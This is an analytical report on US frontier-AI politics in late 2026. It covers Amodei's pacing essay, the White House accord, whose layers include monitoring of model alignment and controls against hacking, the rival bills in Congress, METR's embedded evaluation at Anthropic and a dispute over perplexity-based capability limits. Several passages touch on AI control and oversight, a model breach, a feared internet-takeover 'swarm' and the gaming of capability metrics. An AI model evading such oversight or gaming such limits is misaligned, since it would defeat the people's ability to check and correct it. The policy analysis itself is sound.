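David Sacks, by then a former White House adviser, replied that night by daring OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, their call was "just another bid for regulatory capture" or an election trick. The dare was a useful test because it concerned the companies' actions rather than their statements, but it was also harsh, since a company that slows down alone may lose to a less careful competitor. Altman had made that excuse harder for OpenAI to use by calling embedded evaluators a "great idea", promising that the company would adopt them, and saying that it did not need a new law or an antitrust exemption to start work on safety.

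Without an antitrust exemption, competitors who agree to limit what they produce may be breaking the law, even if their aim is safety. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) nevertheless called the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse" and proposed another way to organise safety talks. A narrow exemption for sharing test results would be easier to defend than one for agreeing on release dates, because agreements on release dates could also protect profits.

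In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but objected to letting the industry police itself. Karpf noted that Anthropic was ahead of OpenAI and preparing to sell shares to the public. If every company slowed down equally, Anthropic would stay ahead. Trent went further and called existential risk Anthropic's marketing department. That suspicion fits the publicity, but does less to explain why Musk and Altman would endorse a message that promotes a competitor.

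On Monday 14 September President Trump dismissed the efforts to limit AI as a "conspiracy". Vice President JD Vance was cautious, and Johnson largely deferred to the White House, according to ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026). House Democrats met in private on Tuesday to discuss AI, and Sanders held his briefing for senators on Wednesday. The division did not entirely follow party lines, as Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, had opened an investigation of OpenAI over the breach the week before.

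Meanwhile, the Senate talks had produced a draft bill that would have given AI companies a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm, and let the government block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. It would also have overridden state AI laws. By 16 September, Congress had almost no chance left of passing AI legislation before the November election, according to Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*.

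Two weeks later, talks between Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar had stalled. Cruz told Everett and Gold (*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026) that the parties did not yet agree on the bill, so the committee could not consider it until after the election, and that he was "frustrated by that". He also blocked a bill for an AI Safety Board.

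In John Kingdon's terms, senators recognised a problem and had a proposal, but the politics were unfavourable. The essay appeared when the talks had the most momentum, but they still failed. The companies' support may not have mattered if the dispute was about whether the federal government or the states should make the rules, since people who agree that AI is dangerous disagree about overriding state protections.

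### The accord of 29 September

On the day that Cruz's comments appeared, Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Amodei, Musk, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia signed for their companies. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, set out its four layers:

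- Controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, and prevent it from hacking other systems.
- An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator that checks them again.
- An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord created no legal duties, though it states that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Vance also praised working with the companies rather than regulating them, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*,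 summarized the terms for the companies as pressing ahead, sounding optimistic and policing themselves.

The same day, Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (The White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026) treats the order and the accord as separate documents, and only the order had legal force. Because the order dealt with terminology, it would be wrong to say that Trump responded to the warnings with an executive order on AI safety.

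Trump signed a safety agreement with some of the campaign's leaders within 15 days of calling the campaign a conspiracy, but he still opposed new rules. The accord contained none, and none of its four layers covered pacing. It had companies improve their own safety without waiting for a law, which was closer to what Sacks had demanded than to what Amodei had proposed.

There was also some movement on China, the subject of Amodei's third step. In September, the White House moved to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei (2026) welcomed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. A hotline helps governments respond once something has gone wrong, but it does not limit how fast either country develops AI.

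### Auditors and deadlines

Trump then announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal AI policy and deal with companies and public groups, according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy*. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it.

The accord set no deadlines, but the White House published some on 3 December, after the force met the six companies. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team to monitor safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards and should aim to have held a meeting of an independent board committee. As of 6 December, the promises were still voluntary and the auditors had no deadline for finishing their work, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors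 to ‘monitor model safety’*.

Dates make the promises easier to check. In January anyone can ask whether Meta or Nvidia has hired an auditor. It will be harder to judge whether the audits are good, because each company hires its own auditor. That arrangement worked badly in the Gujarat pollution experiment.

Anthropic acted before the deadline, announcing on 15 October that it had started to give METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) linked this to both Amodei's September commitment and the accord. But METR's staff had been working at the company since 12 August, a month before the essay, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Amodei's public promise therefore did not start the arrangement, though it may have expanded it and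 made it harder to end.

On 5 November, METR published the first results from this kind of access. It was free to share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had secured the right to disclose this removal. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster, which is a legitimate worry for anyone who wants a slower race. But the removal means that readers have to trust METR's judgement of evidence they cannot see.

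### Three bills after the election

Democrats won control of Congress in November, and the new members were due to take their seats in January. In early December, lawmakers put forward two new proposals for regulating frontier AI and a revised version of an earlier one. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) considered the two new proposals the strongest so far. The table compares all three with the essay and the accord.

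| Text | Who checks the models | Power to stop a model | Limits on pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's essay | Independent evaluators working inside each company | Not one of its three steps | Yes, agreed among companies with government help |
| White House accord | An auditor or evaluator hired by each company | None | None |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators working inside each company | The Commerce Secretary can block a release | Yes, the government can set them |
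| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | No release without government approval | Not directly |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations | The government can block a dangerous model | Not directly |

Democratic Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs wrote the SAFE draft with the Republican Celeste Maloy. It would let CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, limit how fast a company's models improve or how many resources go into developing them. CAISI could also require a set level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would amount to a power to ban fully automated AI research. Developers would be liable for some unintended harm their models cause to others.

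SAFE would also require tests before a company uses a model internally. A law that applied only at release, such as one requiring a licence to sell, would not have covered one of the models in the Hugging Face breach, a research prototype that OpenAI never planned to release.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before any release, which Hashim and colleagues see as formalizing what the Trump administration already does case by case. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte, the Republican who introduced the original with Trahan, did not sponsor the new version, though the two were still talking.

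All three would leave stronger state laws in place. That is a major change from the September Senate draft and the original FRONTIER Act, both of which would have overridden state laws. The draft Anthropic circulated in October would also have overridden them.

None of the three is close to becoming law. The current Congress ends in early January, and any bill it has not passed must start again in the next one. President Trump can also veto a bill, and Congress needs two-thirds of each chamber to override him. SAFE's power to issue emergency orders would begin almost immediately, but most of its provisions would take effect 18 months after passage. If Congress passed it in March 2027, those provisions would start in September 2028. Amodei estimated that a swarm that could take over the internet would arrive at least a year before then, between March and September 2027.

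### A proposal to limit capability

Amodei's second essay, published in November, outlined a law based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing. Amodei still considered a complete halt impractical and undesirable. Mowshowitz (2026) complained in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei had opened by asserting, without argument, that AI would turn out well if everyone did their job.

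On 30 November, Altman and Brockman proposed a different kind of limit. Under their proposal, AI companies would agree on how far their models may exceed human ability, and would raise the limit only after showing they had adequate safeguards. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

Such an agreement needs a measure of models' ability. Following Pachocki, they suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text (lower is better). To calculate it, a tester takes the probability *p* that the model gave to each word that actually came next, averages −ln *p* over the text, and raises *e* to that average. A model that gives each of those words a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, as if it were guessing among eight equally likely words.

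Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also argued that limiting perplexity would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful actions. A company could use it to make a model much better at breaking into computers, for example, without improving its prediction of ordinary text.

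The exchange was more specific than anything the companies had said in September. They had agreed to slow down and were now disputing how to measure speed, which any workable agreement has to settle. But neither company had yet accepted a limit, and a long technical dispute would also suit a company that wanted to look cooperative without slowing down.

### Which causes explain which results

**The breach** has the best evidence behind it. Amodei named it as one of his two reasons, Hawley investigated it, and companies agreed in the accord to make sure that their models do not hack other systems. Anthropic and Meta had reported incidents of their own by then, so that clause may reflect several cases. Still, no other event of the summer matches the text of the accord as closely. The breach explains the timing less well, because seven weeks passed between the news and the rush of activity in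 September. The summer recess accounts for some of the delay, but the gap also suggests that lawmakers needed more than the breach to prompt them.

Coxon's resignation probably prompted the pleas to keep the House in session, which came within days of it and before the essay. Coxon and Hubinger also made the danger easy to understand, whereas understanding the breach required an explanation of test environments and stolen credentials. But members of Congress were also returning from their break to an election campaign, which would have raised their interest in any popular subject.

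Later results are more likely to have been influenced by Amodei's essay if they contain its more unusual ideas. Suppose a reader initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the essay influenced the accord and a 50% chance that it influenced SAFE. The accord's auditor clause should barely change the first estimate, because independent audits had been a common proposal since the pause letter of 2023. If the clause had a 90% chance of appearing with the essay's influence and a 70% chance without it, the estimate should rise only to 56%. Government limits on the growth of AI capabilities, which SAFE contains, are much rarer in bills. If they had a 60% chance of appearing with the essay's influence and a 10% chance without it, the estimate for SAFE should rise to 86%. These percentages are assumptions used to illustrate the reasoning.

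However, Beyer and the other sponsors could have taken the idea of pacing from the employees' July statement, which used the word before Amodei did. SAFE's evaluators would work for the government, whereas Amodei suggested independent groups such as METR. In that respect, the draft is closer to his banking example, in which official supervisors work inside banks.

The accord has less in common with the essay. It combines internal controls, internal checks, an outside auditor and a board committee, which is how large companies usually oversee their accounts. On 4 August, the administration had also discussed with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others a framework for evaluating models, which it declined to publish. The essay may have given Trump a reason to hold a public signing in September, but voluntary cooperation on testing was already his administration's policy.

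The approaching **election** gave lawmakers a reason to talk about AI, and Berkowitz observed that they had suddenly realised they could gain politically by cracking down. But it also left the Senate too little time to agree on a bill. The Democrats' victory best explains why preemption disappeared from the December proposals. If Anthropic's lobbying had been the main influence, the proposals would be more likely to resemble its October draft.

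Anger over data centres explains little of what politicians proposed, though it may have persuaded them that voters cared about AI. The accord and the three bills concern the safety of models, not electricity costs or water. Trump combined the accord with support for building more data centres, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers*, so he was probably not trying to calm local opposition.

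The results reached different points on the chain from exposure to a binding rule:

| Step | Position in early December 2026 | Main causes, as far as the evidence shows |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Most Americans had heard about the call for a slowdown | The warnings and the coverage of them |
| Attention | House members asked for more time in session, and Hawley opened an investigation | The breach, Coxon's resignation and the election |
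| Belief | Polls showed widespread worry, but no clear rise after the warnings | Uncertain |
| Stated position | Four rival companies' leaders supported pacing, while Trump opposed new rules | Amodei's essay, for the companies |
| Official action | The accord, the Super Intelligence Force and three proposals in Congress | Existing policy and the breach for the accord, and the election and the idea of pacing for the proposals |
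| Binding rule | No new federal law on frontier models | |

The US government had shown in June that it could compel a company to act, when its export controls took Anthropic's models off the market. Those controls were stronger than anything in the accord, and they came before the breach, the employees' statement and the essay.

### Whether the companies slowed down

The best evidence on the pace of AI progress comes from METR's work at Anthropic, which ended on 29 October. METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was very uncertain about this estimate and would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

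The estimate rests mainly on an index that combines many test scores. Bot Mutiny reports that the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. All these figures are above 1, so it is clearer that growth sped up than by how much.

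At 1.9 times its old rate, Anthropic could slow down modestly and still move faster than it used to. A cut of a quarter would bring it to about 1.4 times the old rate, and returning to that rate would take a cut of nearly half. Amodei had made the same point when he wrote that progress would "still seem fast" under his plan.

However, METR's figures are a poor test of whether Anthropic kept its word after 12 September. They cover about a year of progress, and only the last seven weeks came after the essay. A company that decided in September to spend longer on safety would already have had models in training, so the effect might not show in test scores until 2027.

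The companies have clearly changed how others can check on them. Anthropic let evaluators in and published proposals for binding limits, and Amodei described several voluntary measures as first steps towards following those proposals. OpenAI promised to accept embedded evaluators and postponed its sale of shares, a delay Altman attributed to the amount of safety work still to do. The delay may reduce pressure from investors, but it does not slow model training. By early December, none of this was evidence of slower progress, so the companies had not yet passed the test that Sacks set them.
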